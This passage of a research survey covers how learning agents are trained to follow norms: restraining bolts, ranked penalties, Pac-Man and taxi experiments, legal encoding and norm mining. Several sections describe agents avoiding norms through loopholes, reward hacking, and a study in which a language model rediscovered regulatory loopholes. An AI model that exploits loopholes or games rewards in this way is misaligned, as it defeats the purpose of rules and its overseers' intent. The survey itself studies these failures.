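Separate Q-functions also let the operator make some changes after training. To suspend a norm, the operator multiplies its Q-function by zero. In one test, a permission to take wood came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then left the other trees alone. Suspending a norm may require solving the inequalities again, but not repeating the slower first stage. However, each Q-function estimates what will happen if the merchant keeps following its original policy, so its behaviour after a change may not be the best possible. The operator still cannot add a norm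 that the merchant has never trained with.

The first stage takes a great deal of time and memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, and every norm multiplies the number of states. Although a person could solve the sunset test's map at a glance, computing the two punishments for it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

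### Relaxing the ranking

A strict ranking also lets even a small risk of violating the top norm override everything else. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, so the car never leaves the garage, whatever its passengers want or its other norms require.

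They replace the ranking with a score for whole policies. Each norm adds to the score the share of its possible violations that the policy avoids, multiplied by a power of a number b. With b = 10, the task reward, as a share of the maximum, has a weight of 1, the lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 10, and the next norm has a weight of 100. A policy can therefore offset a one-point rise in the percentage of top-norm violations with a ten-point fall for the norm below. A larger b brings the score closer to a strict ranking.

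This again allows more violations in exchange for more reward, but at a limited rate. In Pac-Man, where the maximum score is 1,795 and there are four chances to eat a ghost, about 180 extra points would justify eating one more ghost in 25 games. Since the reward counts only as a share of its maximum, no reward, however large, can justify unlimited violations. For a parking rule, allowing some violations seems better than having a car that avoids them by never leaving the garage. For collisions, a public authority should probably choose b, since that choice determines how much danger to accept for a more useful car.

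The method searches for punishments instead of calculating them. For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5,000 points, trained five policies with each and kept the combination with the best score. The largest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, so a full search with runs that long would take around 2,500 core-hours. Unlike the earlier algorithm, the search doesn't need to list every policy, so it can work with neural networks, which estimate values for situations the agent has never seen.

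### Hungry and vegan at once

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a small Pac-Man maze with two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Besides the vegan norm, they used a "hungry" norm that obliges Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The hungry norm conflicts with the vegan norm and takes priority over it. Another norm obliges Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. Each result is an average over 20 trained policies, with 10,000 games for each.

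| Norms in training | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games where the hungry norm was violated | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan and standing still | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

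With the vegan norm alone, Pac-Man ate about 0.009 ghosts per game. The supervisor that filtered moves had allowed about 0.04 per game, in a larger maze where ghosts are easier to avoid. Two other methods, which correct a policy by planning, averaged 0.06 and 0.19. Both need a model of how the game works, whereas the bolt needs only the violation conditions.

The conflict between the norms is a harder test. The ideal is to eat exactly one ghost, and PPO came close to it. In the version with the extra norm, Pac-Man almost always obeyed the contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still.

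DQN did badly with the same two norms. Pac-Man violated the hungry norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In at least half of the games, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. Some of those games may have ended early because a ghost caught it, but Pac-Man can also put off the 100-point deadline by not scoring. Punishing violations was meant to stop agents from stalling for rewards, but it may not work when the agent controls the deadline.

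The method also depends on correct facts. When the norm protected only orange ghosts, DQN ate 0.05 of them per game if it received the game's features directly, and 0.10 if it worked from images. The colours of frightened ghosts are so pale that they are hard to tell apart. With images, training failed altogether on the sets of norms that combined the hungry norm with the others. The punishment for not eating a ghost arrives long after the missed opportunity, and the network didn't learn to connect them. The program supplied the correct facts about violations even in the image tests. A real taxi would have to detect violations itself, and errors would lead to undeserved or missing punishments.

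### Ruling out policies instead of punishing them

Makarova and Abbas proposed a method in 2025 that uses no punishments. As Alcaraz describes it, the agent first learns how likely each action in each state is to lead to each other state. A program expands this model into a tree of possible futures and checks at each point whether certain formulas are true, a technique called model checking. The formulas belong to a deontic logic of agency, which concerns what an agent "sees to it" will happen. Some describe the norms, and others the agent's mission.

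The program passes the results back towards the start of the tree along every transition with a probability above a set threshold. It then looks for a policy that completes the mission and avoids states that would break a norm. The restraining bolt uses rewards to discourage unlawful policies, whereas this method removes them before comparing the rest, so even a very large reward cannot lead the agent to choose one.

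The threshold means that a remote possibility of a violation doesn't rule out an action, so a car using this method could leave the garage. Makarova and Abbas respond to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary by saying that engineers would base it on empirical studies and risk assessments. Such a threshold is easier to defend in public than a punishment of 57.5 points, because a regulator can discuss an acceptable probability without knowing the agent's rewards.

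The method guarantees that the policy avoids violating states and is at least locally optimal, so no small change would improve it. It can also show which future led the agent to reject an action. Only the ordered version of the bolts offers a comparable guarantee, and the Pac-Man experiments had to rely on test games.

The guarantees depend on a good model of the environment, and Alcaraz doubts that an agent in the real world could store one. Even the taxi on its small grid has eight actions at each step, which gives 32,768 sequences of five moves. The method also assumes that some policy satisfies all the norms. If one norm required eating a ghost before scoring 100 points and another forbade eating ghosts, the method would find no way to finish the game without breaking a norm, whereas the PPO agent usually ate one ghost and went on to win.

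## Escaping a norm without violating it

The training methods described so far discourage violations, but they do not stop an agent from arranging for a norm not to apply. In Alcaraz's grid, a taxi was exempt from the speed limit if it was late, and it counted as late if it was evening and it had a passenger on board. The taxi waited for evening so that it could drive fast. Its total of 140.5 points was 145 for collecting and delivering the passenger minus 4.5, which implies nine fast moves at half a point each. The same moves at the slow speed would have lost it nine points, so waiting gained it only 4.5.

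Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, use the term norm avoidance for behaviour that follows the formal rules of a norm but exploits a loophole to get around its purpose. The judge can't detect it, because a taxi that is late on purpose produces the same argument, "late", as one delayed by an accident, and that argument defeats the speed limit in both cases.

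How often an agent relies on a permission doesn't show whether it is practising avoidance either. In the 2026 Pac-Man tests by Neufeld and colleagues, one set of norms protected orange ghosts and permitted eating blue ones. The DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game under these norms and 1.85 with no norms. This was ordinary use of a permission, since it always held and the agent did nothing to bring it about.

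Norm avoidance also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote but badly on what the designer wanted. An agent that avoids a norm may do its task well, and the problem is how it does it. The two can occur together, as they arguably did with the taxi, whose designer had removed the penalty for keeping a customer waiting. Repairing the reward would have been enough in this case, because with a penalty of one point per step, each step of waiting would have lost the taxi a point and saved it at most half a point by turning a slow move into a fast one.

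People avoid norms too. Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which Alcaraz attributes partly to people wanting a permitted reason to go outside. Alcaraz also describes a vegan Pac-Man that may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when it is next to one. Ghosts are worth points, so Pac-Man has a reason to seek out orange ones.

Alcaraz gives no results for that example, but Neufeld and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022, in which the ban on eating ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had violated it. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts, 55 of them in violation of the ban. Under a permanent ban, it ate 43, all of them violations. Neufeld and colleagues think violations rose because the points from permitted ghosts influenced what Pac-Man learned, and so led it more often into places where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost.

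### Who defeated the norm

Alcaraz's formal definition covers any step in which an agent does not comply with a defeated norm. It sets two conditions for such a step to be legitimate:

- **External cause:** something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no path to its goal that complies with the norm.
- **Another goal:** the agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no other compliant path would have left the norm in force.

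As worded, the definition requires both conditions, but Alcaraz's own test cases accept behaviour that meets only one. Those cases fit a simpler rule, under which an agent may disregard a defeated norm if it cannot reach its goal by complying and it either did not cause the defeat or caused it while pursuing another goal that it could not reach otherwise.

To decide whether the agent caused the defeat, Alcaraz adds a Q-function, Q_D, that estimates whether norm n will be defeated. Its signal is −1 while the norm is defeated and 0 otherwise. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it takes action a in state s when some available action x has a higher value:

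Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

Q_D keeps the worst value on the path ahead instead of adding up the signals. If it added them, an agent would seem more responsible for a defeat simply because it took a longer route afterwards.

Applied to the examples, the simpler rule gives these results:

| Behaviour | Did the agent cause the defeat? | Could it reach its goal by complying? | Did the defeat serve another goal? | Result |
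|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi waits for evening | Yes, if it could have delivered earlier | Yes, by driving slowly | No | Avoidance |
| Pac-Man seeks out an orange ghost for the points | Yes | Yes, by eating food | No | Avoidance |
| An orange ghost traps Pac-Man | No | No | – | Legitimate |
| Someone adopts a dog to be allowed out | Yes | No | No | Avoidance |
| Someone adopts a dog because they want one | Yes | No | Yes | Legitimate |

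The test of responsibility is less reliable than the table suggests. If evening would have come before the taxi could finish its trip, every choice leads to the same Q_D of −1, so the taxi is not responsible under the test. Q_D reflects the fact that the speed limit will lapse, but not that waiting makes it lapse for longer. The taxi still fails the simpler rule, because it could have reached the building at the legal speed.

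The test can also be too strict. Alcaraz sees no problem with someone who adopted a dog before the lockdown. But if an agent trained in a world with occasional lockdowns, adopting a dog would raise the chance of a future exception, and the agent would count as responsible under the test. In Pac-Man, where the ghosts wander at random, almost every move slightly changes the chance of ending up next to one, so any move but the safest would make Pac-Man responsible. A tolerance margin, like the one Alcaraz uses for violations, would reduce this problem.

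### Three remedies and six test cases

Ordinary violation signals miss avoidance because of how they are calculated. Let C be −1 if the agent does not comply with a norm and 0 if it does, and let D be −1 if the norm is defeated and 0 if not. The violation signal is then

V = min(0, C − D).

A taxi that speeds without an excuse gets −1 − 0 = −1, while one that speeds after making itself late gets −1 − (−1) = 0. Alcaraz therefore adds a signal for non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated. The agent has to learn from this signal in a second stage of training, because it must first learn which actions lead to a norm's defeat. It also has to remember which norms it has defeated.

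The three proposed remedies use this signal in a lexicographic ranking:

| Remedy | What the agent compares, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | Violations; non-compliance with norms it defeated; reward |
| Lex-C ("compliant") | Violations; non-compliance with norms it defeated; goals reached; non-compliance with any norm; reward |
| Lex-O ("opportunist") | As Lex-C, but ignoring non-compliance with a norm that it defeated on a compliant path to another goal |

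Alcaraz tested them, and an agent that maximises only reward, on six small cases. In the two energy cases, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The household wants to buy energy while it is cheap and store it. In the two tram cases, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
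|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road and there is no way round | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The household could take too little energy so that it may buy more | Take the optimal amount and buy none | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The household could take less so that its neighbours get more | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
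| The tram could wait for extra passengers, then speed | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | Wait, obey the limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex drives on the pavement even when there is another route. The obstacle has defeated the norm, so Lex considers only the reward. Lex-C takes the longer route, but it won't let the household buy energy after sharing, because the household itself defeated the restriction. Lex-O permits the purchase because sharing was a goal.

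Lex-O's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases are tiny graphs in which every action has only one possible result, and Alcaraz derived the desired behaviour from the same definition that guided the remedies. The comparison with a reward-only agent is also too easy, since that agent violated the norm in three of its five failures. A better comparison would be the agent from the taxi grid, which minimises violations before it maximises reward. In the first energy case, that agent would presumably take too little from the pool and then buy, which the remedies are meant to prevent. Alcaraz says that no existing method can rule out norm avoidance.

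The remedies can also remove exceptions that the designer wanted the agent to use. Suppose an on-duty taxi may stop on an ordinary street because the nearest car park is two kilometres away. Lex-C and Lex-O would still send it to the car park, because it can collect the customer in either place and both remedies rank compliance, even with a defeated norm, above the reward. The customer's wait affects only the reward. Alcaraz's definition leads to the same result, since a compliant path to the goal exists. Lex, the simplest remedy, would let the taxi stop, so it works best for this rule. The others would need a limit on how long a detour the taxi must make.

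All three remedies also have the problem of the car that never leaves the garage, because they rank non-compliance with self-defeated norms above goals and reward. Alcaraz suggests a tolerance margin when results are uncertain.

### Goals as a guide to intent

The remedies work only if what the designer meant a norm to allow can be inferred from the agent's goals and available paths. In both tram cases, the tram waits for more passengers and becomes late, but the wait is avoidance in one and legitimate in the other. The main difference is whether the designer listed serving the busy stop as a goal.

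In the energy cases, a household might exploit this by sharing the smallest amount that counts and then buying as much energy as it likes, because a goal in Alcaraz's model is either reached or not reached. Lex-O would permit the purchase, so the loophole would now be in the definition of sharing rather than in the norm.

Two agents could also defeat norms for each other. One taxi might block a road so that another may drive on the pavement, and the two could swap roles the next day. For each taxi, the norm's defeat has an external cause. Alcaraz recognises the general problem of such collaboration but leaves it to future work.

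A further difficulty is that norms can have exceptions for different reasons. A car that mounts the pavement to let a fire engine pass still has a reason to stay off the pavement, but a more important duty outweighs it, so the car should disturb pedestrians as little as possible. An exception for taxis picking up passengers may instead mean that the authorities do not object to a brief stop, in which case the taxi does not necessarily have to keep as close to the norm as it can. Alcaraz doubts that an algorithm can tell these situations apart without more expert knowledge, and suggests reasoning explicitly about the agent's intentions.

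For now, an analysis of goals and paths can detect an agent that triggers an exception only to use it, but not whether a particular purpose is good enough. Someone familiar with the norm has to specify which goals justify an exception and how much of each goal the agent must achieve.

### Owing more than the letter of the rule

Alcaraz argues that artificial agents should behave ideally and not just permissibly because, unlike people, they have no rights and cannot have insincere intentions. Alcaraz's example is a law against adopting a dog to escape lockdown. People can lie about why they adopted a dog, and the law would probably also stop genuine dog lovers. People also have a right to adopt a dog, even if they only want to go outside.

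This removes one objection to a stricter standard but doesn't show that the standard should be stricter. An agent without rights of its own may still act for someone who has them. If the law lets households buy energy after using less from the pool, a household could reasonably complain that its software gives up an advantage available to a neighbour who manages energy by hand. Alcaraz also cites a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues in which people applied different moral norms to humans and robots. That supports treating agents differently from humans, but not necessarily more strictly.

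Scale is a better argument. A city can tolerate a few drivers who make themselves late so that they can speed, but a fleet of taxis with the same policy would do it every evening. The designer can also change the fleet's policy without restricting anyone's private life. These reasons support a stricter standard where avoidance endangers people or defeats the purpose of a public rule. They are much less convincing when the agent helps its owner use an option that lawmakers deliberately left open.

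### Closing one loophole at a time

Better drafting could prevent some of these cases, but someone has to notice the loophole first. For the taxi, the designer could add the argument "the taxi could have set off earlier", which attacks "late" and so restores the speed limit. For the lockdown, lawmakers could limit the exception to dogs that people already owned, although new dogs also need walks.

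In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when rule-makers keep repairing loopholes. They built 72 simulated environments, 32 based on real regulations with historical amendments removed. A language model proposed strategies and learned from scores based on their simulated results. It saw the rules and the scoring criteria but was not told to look for loopholes. After each round, the system wrote a patch for every successful loophole, and strategies that violated a patch earned no reward.

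The model rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the historical amendments. The untrained model found 54% when sampled for the same number of strategies, so training added to what the model could already find. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found overall. In five environments, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Most of the best scores came early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Later strategies often kept the same basic trick and adapted it to the wording of the patches.

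This is good evidence that patching a rule's wording can go on endlessly. It is weaker evidence against careful drafting, because a language model wrote the patches and many of them left the underlying incentive in place. The regulations and their consequences were also simulated, and another model judged whether a strategy matched a historical loophole. That model agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

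The experiment also shows a limit of Alcaraz's definition. In one environment, a traveller seeks the cheapest flight, and the model's plan includes booking a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover and taking only hand luggage so that no suitcase travels on. If the airline's rules do not yet forbid skipping a flight, the traveller has complied with every norm and triggered no exception. Alcaraz's remedies detect non-compliance with a defeated norm, so they would not flag this plan.

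Where avoidance depends on an exception, one general rule could replace many separate patches. The judge could include the argument "the agent brought this about itself", which attacks any exception the agent caused, and a counterargument for cases where the agent was pursuing another approved goal. A taxi that made itself late would then still be bound by the speed limit. Speeding would be an ordinary violation, and stakeholders could dispute the recorded reason. But the judge would need a history of the taxi's choices, because its present position and passenger do not show why it is late.

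Liu and colleagues suggest running loophole-seeking models on draft rules to expose gaps that regulators would otherwise discover only after someone had exploited them. They stress that human experts still have to check each proposed loophole, since a strategy that works in the simulation may not work under the actual law.

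## Where the norms and their exceptions come from

Someone has to write a rule down before anyone can apply or patch it. The taxi's judge needs the ban on stopping, the exceptions, the attacks between them and a definition of "parking nearby" before it can return a verdict. Alcaraz expects a manufacturer to have the resources for this but doubts that ordinary users have the time or expertise. Encoding law is also slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal figures from large projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, a 300-page act would take one coder 60 to 75 working days.

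### Encoding traffic rules by hand

To encode Queensland's overtaking rules, Bhuiyan and colleagues first pick out the atoms of each provision, which are statements that can be true or false. They then identify what it obliges, permits or forbids, arrange it in if-then form, and write the result in defeasible deontic logic. Rule 140 forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. It becomes:

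- r140: ⇒ F(overtake)
- r140e: clear_view, can_safely_overtake ⇒ P(overtake)
- r140e > r140

The word "unless" has become a separate permission that takes priority over the ban.

Encoding Rule 141, on overtaking to the left of a vehicle, takes 13 atoms and eight rules (one prohibition and seven permissions). One permission covers motorcyclists who filter between lanes in compliance with section 151A. The encoding represents this with a single atom, "lawfully lane filtering", so a program cannot work out whether the exception applies until someone also encodes section 151A.

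It is easy to make mistakes when encoding traffic rules. The if-then version of rule 140 prohibits "not overtake", which would forbid drivers from staying behind. The mistake in rule 141 is harder to spot. The rule lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe, but the encoding also requires a marked lane. A car that safely passed a broken-down van on a road without lane markings would break the encoded rule but not the real one.

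To test the encoding, Bhuiyan and colleagues built a compliance checker and compared its assessments with those of ordinary drivers and experts. They used 40 overtaking manoeuvres in eight scenarios. Each scenario had one clearly legal manoeuvre, one clearly illegal one and three borderline ones, which were close to one of the checker's thresholds, such as the one for a safe distance. In the clear cases, participants agreed with the checker 84% of the time on whether a manoeuvre was legal and 86% of the time on why a manoeuvre was illegal. In the borderline cases, both figures were about 59%.

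Bhuiyan and colleagues take the 59% agreement as a sign that the borderline cases were indeed borderline. But then those cases can't test the encoding, since both high agreement and agreement near 50% would count in its favour. The clear cases are better evidence, although disagreement on about one verdict in six is a lot for manoeuvres that were meant to be obvious. Drivers can also be wrong about the law. Bhuiyan and colleagues acknowledge that only the courts can interpret it authoritatively in Australia, so they had no official encoding to compare theirs with.

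An encoding that stays close to the original wording is easier to check. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) presents the junction rules of the UK Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run, so that people and vehicles could eventually share one text. Using Logical English doesn't settle what counts as a "safe gap" in rule 171. The Code mixes two kinds of rule. Those containing "MUST" or "MUST NOT" restate the law, and breaking them is an offence, while most of the others describe how a good driver behaves. If a coder wrote them all as plain obligations, the judge would treat breaking any of them as an offence.

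Even experienced coders encode the same legal text very differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, first independently and then after agreeing on a common set of terms. The table shows how often their encodings matched in meaning.

| | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Working independently | About 50% | About 3% |
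| With agreed terms | 85% | 26–53% |

Agreeing on terms helped a great deal, but about half or more of the rules still differed. Some differences may be harmless, because two sets of rules can divide up a provision differently and still give the same verdicts. Others would make a taxi's compliance depend on who encoded the law.

### Translation by language model

Horner and colleagues tested whether language models could do the translation. They used the complaint-handling part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which DeepSeek-R1 first split into short snippets. They prompted each model to define the atoms, set out the if-then structure, identify the obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and then write the rules. The prompt also contained three worked examples. The test covered 22 snippets, which experts had already encoded using 69 terms and 52 rules.

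In the table, a full match means that both the conditions and the conclusion of a rule have the same meaning as in the expert's version. Precision is the share of generated rules that match, and recall is the share of the expert's rules that the model found.

| Method | Model | Rules generated | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
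| One snippet at a time | GPT-4o | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| All snippets in one prompt | o4-mini | 47 | 36 | 77% | 69% |
| Further training on 44 other snippets | GPT-4o | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |
| One model extracts terms, another writes rules | DeepSeek-R1, then GPT-4o | 44 | 29 | 66% | 56% |

The best results therefore missed 16 of the expert's 52 rules. However, some of the rules counted as errors came from models being more thorough than the expert. Under one clause, a supplier must explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The expert encoded only the first condition, so when some models encoded both, their extra rules were counted as errors. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

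The more serious problem is that the models often gave the same fact different names in different snippets, although they labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly. Where the expert always used "resolvable15Days", they wrote "resolveIn15Days", "resolvedBy15Days" or "cannotResolveIn15Days". A reasoning program treats these as unrelated facts, so the rules that use them don't fit together.

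Cross-references failed in a similar way. A supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the supplier has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e). The models created suitable atoms for compliance with these clauses but didn't use them when encoding the clauses themselves, so no rule could establish that a supplier had complied. Each rule looks right on its own, but the exception could never apply to a supplier that followed clause (c) and then closed the complaint without consent.

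Horner and colleagues also left out priorities between rules because their text contained few of them. That would be a serious gap in the taxi example, because without the priority that restores the ban when a parking spot is nearby, the taxi exception would block the ban wherever the taxi was on duty.

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, tackle the naming problem by making the model choose from a fixed vocabulary. Their program translates an institution's policies into SHACL, a language for checking whether records in a database meet set conditions. It first splits the documents into sentences, and a language model then classifies each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule at all. The model next writes each rule as a logical formula. For example, "students must register before classes begin" becomes

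∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))).

Fixed instructions turn the formula into a check that reports a violation for any student with no registration on record. At this last stage, a component called the Corpus Adapter matches the model's terms to the institution's existing ones.

Five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, totaling 81 pages, yielded 443 rules. The program classified 86.9% of the rules correctly. It translated 351 of the 443 through logical formulas and had to translate the other 92 directly from English, mostly because the sentences were long or contained lists. In a separate test on 15 rules from the GDPR, the Corpus Adapter raised the number of exactly matching terms from 1 to 11. Horner and colleagues had tried the simpler method of giving the model a list of its earlier terms, but the model reused them where they didn't belong. A curated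 list with synonyms and a way to reject bad matches seems to work better, though the test was small and someone has to write the list.

On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the program's average classification score (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.810 to 0.370. For permissions it was 0.038. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled", but the program normally treats "shall" as a sign of an obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues suggest that a new vocabulary for the Corpus Adapter would fix this. But the adapter runs only at the last stage, after the program has classified the rule, so the classification step would presumably need changing too.

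Exceptions are still PolicyKG's weak point. It records when one rule overrides another, as it did 12 times in the institute's policies, but leaves reasoning about those overrides to a later program. For example, if the registrar may waive a course prerequisite for hardship, a student with a valid waiver could still be flagged for violating the prerequisite until such a program applies the exception.

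### Norms that nobody wrote down

Many norms are unwritten, so there is no text to translate. Norm mining is the attempt to identify them from behaviour, conversations or records, and Alcaraz reviews the methods of the past 15 years. Some methods count how often people do something and propose a norm once the count passes a threshold. Others look for sanctions, or let the agent break norms and learn from the reactions. One tool, Norms Miner, extracted norms from bug reports on open-source software with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74, which means that about a quarter of the norms it reported were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the actual norms.

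Alcaraz advises against methods that rely on trial and error or on questioning other agents for a supervisor like the taxi's. Observation is safer, but it can easily miss prohibitions, because when everybody obeys a ban there are no violations or punishments to see. Some methods therefore treat rare behaviour as a sign of a ban. But behaviour can be rare without being banned, such as taxi drivers singing to their passengers.

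Frequency is no better as evidence of an obligation. Most drivers on a road may stop for coffee at the same service station without any duty to do so. If they also all drive slightly too fast, an agent that learned its norms from their behavior would learn to speed. A program that watched only San Francisco's robotaxis might likewise conclude that stopping in a restricted zone after a drop-off is acceptable, even though the thousands of parking tickets they have received suggest it is not.

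Cranefield and colleagues, whose method Alcaraz includes in the review, instead compare how likely the observed behaviour would be with and without a given norm. This is an improvement because behaviour that people would show anyway no longer counts as evidence of a norm. The method can also allow for some violations. But somebody has to estimate what people would do without the norm, which is often the hardest thing to observe.

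Even a perfect method for mining norms would only establish that a group treats something as a norm. Suppose taxi drivers refuse rides to a poor district and mock colleagues who accept them. The method would identify a norm, because refusals are common and the group punishes exceptions, but an autonomous taxi still shouldn't follow it. A mined norm is best treated as a proposal that an authorized stakeholder can accept or reject.

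### Learning an argument graph from examples

Alcaraz's algorithm ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star) learns the exceptions to a known norm as an argument graph. It takes as input a table of past situations, each labelled with whether the agent took a certain action. Every value in the table becomes an argument, such as "taxi = yes". The algorithm then adds a target argument, τ, which means that the agent takes the action, and another argument, λ, which attacks τ.

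Suppose the action is stopping on the road. In one possible graph, "taxi = yes" attacks λ, and "parking nearby = yes" attacks "taxi = yes". To make a prediction, ARIA removes the arguments that are false in the situation and computes the grounded extension. For a taxi with no parking nearby, "taxi = yes" defeats λ, so τ is accepted and ARIA predicts a stop. If there is parking nearby, "parking nearby = yes" defeats "taxi = yes", so λ defeats τ and ARIA predicts that the taxi will drive on.

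The search for a graph begins with τ alone and changes one attack at a time. Every new attack must connect to τ, directly or through other arguments. ARIA gives each graph the score

h = number of wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)²

and looks for the lowest. The fraction is always less than 1, so it only breaks ties in favour of the simpler graph. If a new attack makes no difference to the predictions, ARIA abandons that line of search. This saves time but can miss an exception that needs two changes before it has any effect.

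Some patterns also require arguments from missing facts. Take a lamp with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. The following attacks, together with λ's attack on τ, give the right answer in all four situations:

- "switch 1 up" attacks λ, and "switch 2 up" attacks "switch 1 up"
- "switch 1 not up" attacks λ, and "switch 2 not up" attacks "switch 1 not up"

Alcaraz's own graph for this pattern leaves out the situation where only the second switch is up, but Alcaraz is right that negative arguments are needed, because ARIA doesn't allow two arguments to attack each other.

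Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that gives no reasons for its predictions. Both trained on 70% of each dataset, and the table shows their average accuracy on the rest over ten runs. A third version of the algorithm also lets arguments support each other.

| Dataset | SVM | ARIA | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% |
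| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% | 97.0% |

ARIA averages 91.5% and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without those data, the SVM leads by 95.9% to 93.9%. A readable graph is worth that two-point gap. None of these datasets concerns norms, so the results show only that ARIA can classify.

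The closest test used 200 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose who should die when a self-driving car can't avoid a crash. The arguments concerned the numbers of people, children and animals harmed and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. In one case, both versions of ARIA predicted that the car should save two people who were crossing legally rather than five who were not.

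The two versions gave different explanations. The basic version's reasons were that the two were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same either way. For the version with support, legality was enough, and nothing in its graph could override it. Both graphs were 98.4% accurate on the same test data, but only the basic version's graph leaves room for children's lives to outweigh the traffic rules. A car's designer who chooses between the algorithms is therefore also making a major moral choice.

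The labels matter as much as the algorithm. If ARIA learns from what drivers did, it will find whatever predicts their behaviour. For example, if drivers often stop illegally when it rains, "raining" will appear in the graph as an exception to the ban. Labels based on verdicts, such as whether a court upheld or cancelled each ticket, would be better. Someone who knows the law should still check each attack, because ARIA adds attacks that reduce errors, whether or not anyone would accept them as reasons.

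### Correcting one case at a time

People give the system more information when they state the reason for a verdict than when they only supply a label. The philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose building up a normative theory from such reasoned verdicts, on the model of precedent in common law. A decided case contains the reasons on each side, the outcome and the reason the decision maker gave for it. That reason then ranks above all the opposing reasons in the case.

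Suppose an on-duty taxi stops on the road for a frail passenger, although there is parking nearby. The judge reports a violation, but a human overseer rules that the stop was permissible because the passenger was frail. This ruling ranks frailty above nearby parking, so the taxi may stop for another frail passenger if parking is again the only reason against stopping. If an overseer forbade that later stop because of the parking, the decision would contradict the earlier ruling, and the system could flag the contradiction.

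Now suppose the stop would also block a bus. The earlier ruling doesn't cover this, so the overseer may forbid the stop because it would delay the bus. Blocking a bus then outranks both frailty and being on duty. The two rulings are consistent, and the theory gains this priority without anyone having to foresee the case.

The reason given for a ruling determines which other cases it covers. If the overseer had permitted the first stop because the passenger was frail and the taxi was on duty, only the two reasons together would outrank parking, and the case of an off-duty taxi with a frail passenger would still be undecided. In the Moral Machine data, one ruling on whether children's lives can outweigh legality would have separated the two graphs that were still tied after 200 unexplained choices.

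Precedents could also refine the rule on reporting foreseeable harm that GRACE, which governs the therapy assistant, learned from its adviser. An overseer could rule that privacy prevails for the patient who plans to run a marathon on a bad knee, because the harm is minor. The earlier case did not involve this combination of reasons, so the new ruling would not contradict it.

But the overseer can draw this distinction only if the system has a term for minor harm and can recognise such harm. Every new term needs a definition that connects it to a patient's messages or a taxi's sensors, so part of the encoding work remains. Early rulings also constrain later ones. A hasty overseer who permitted the first stop because the taxi was on duty would have ranked being on duty above nearby parking, and so removed the police's main objection to taxis stopping on the road. Someone must therefore have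 the authority to overturn a precedent, as a higher court does.

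## Applying norms to language-model agents

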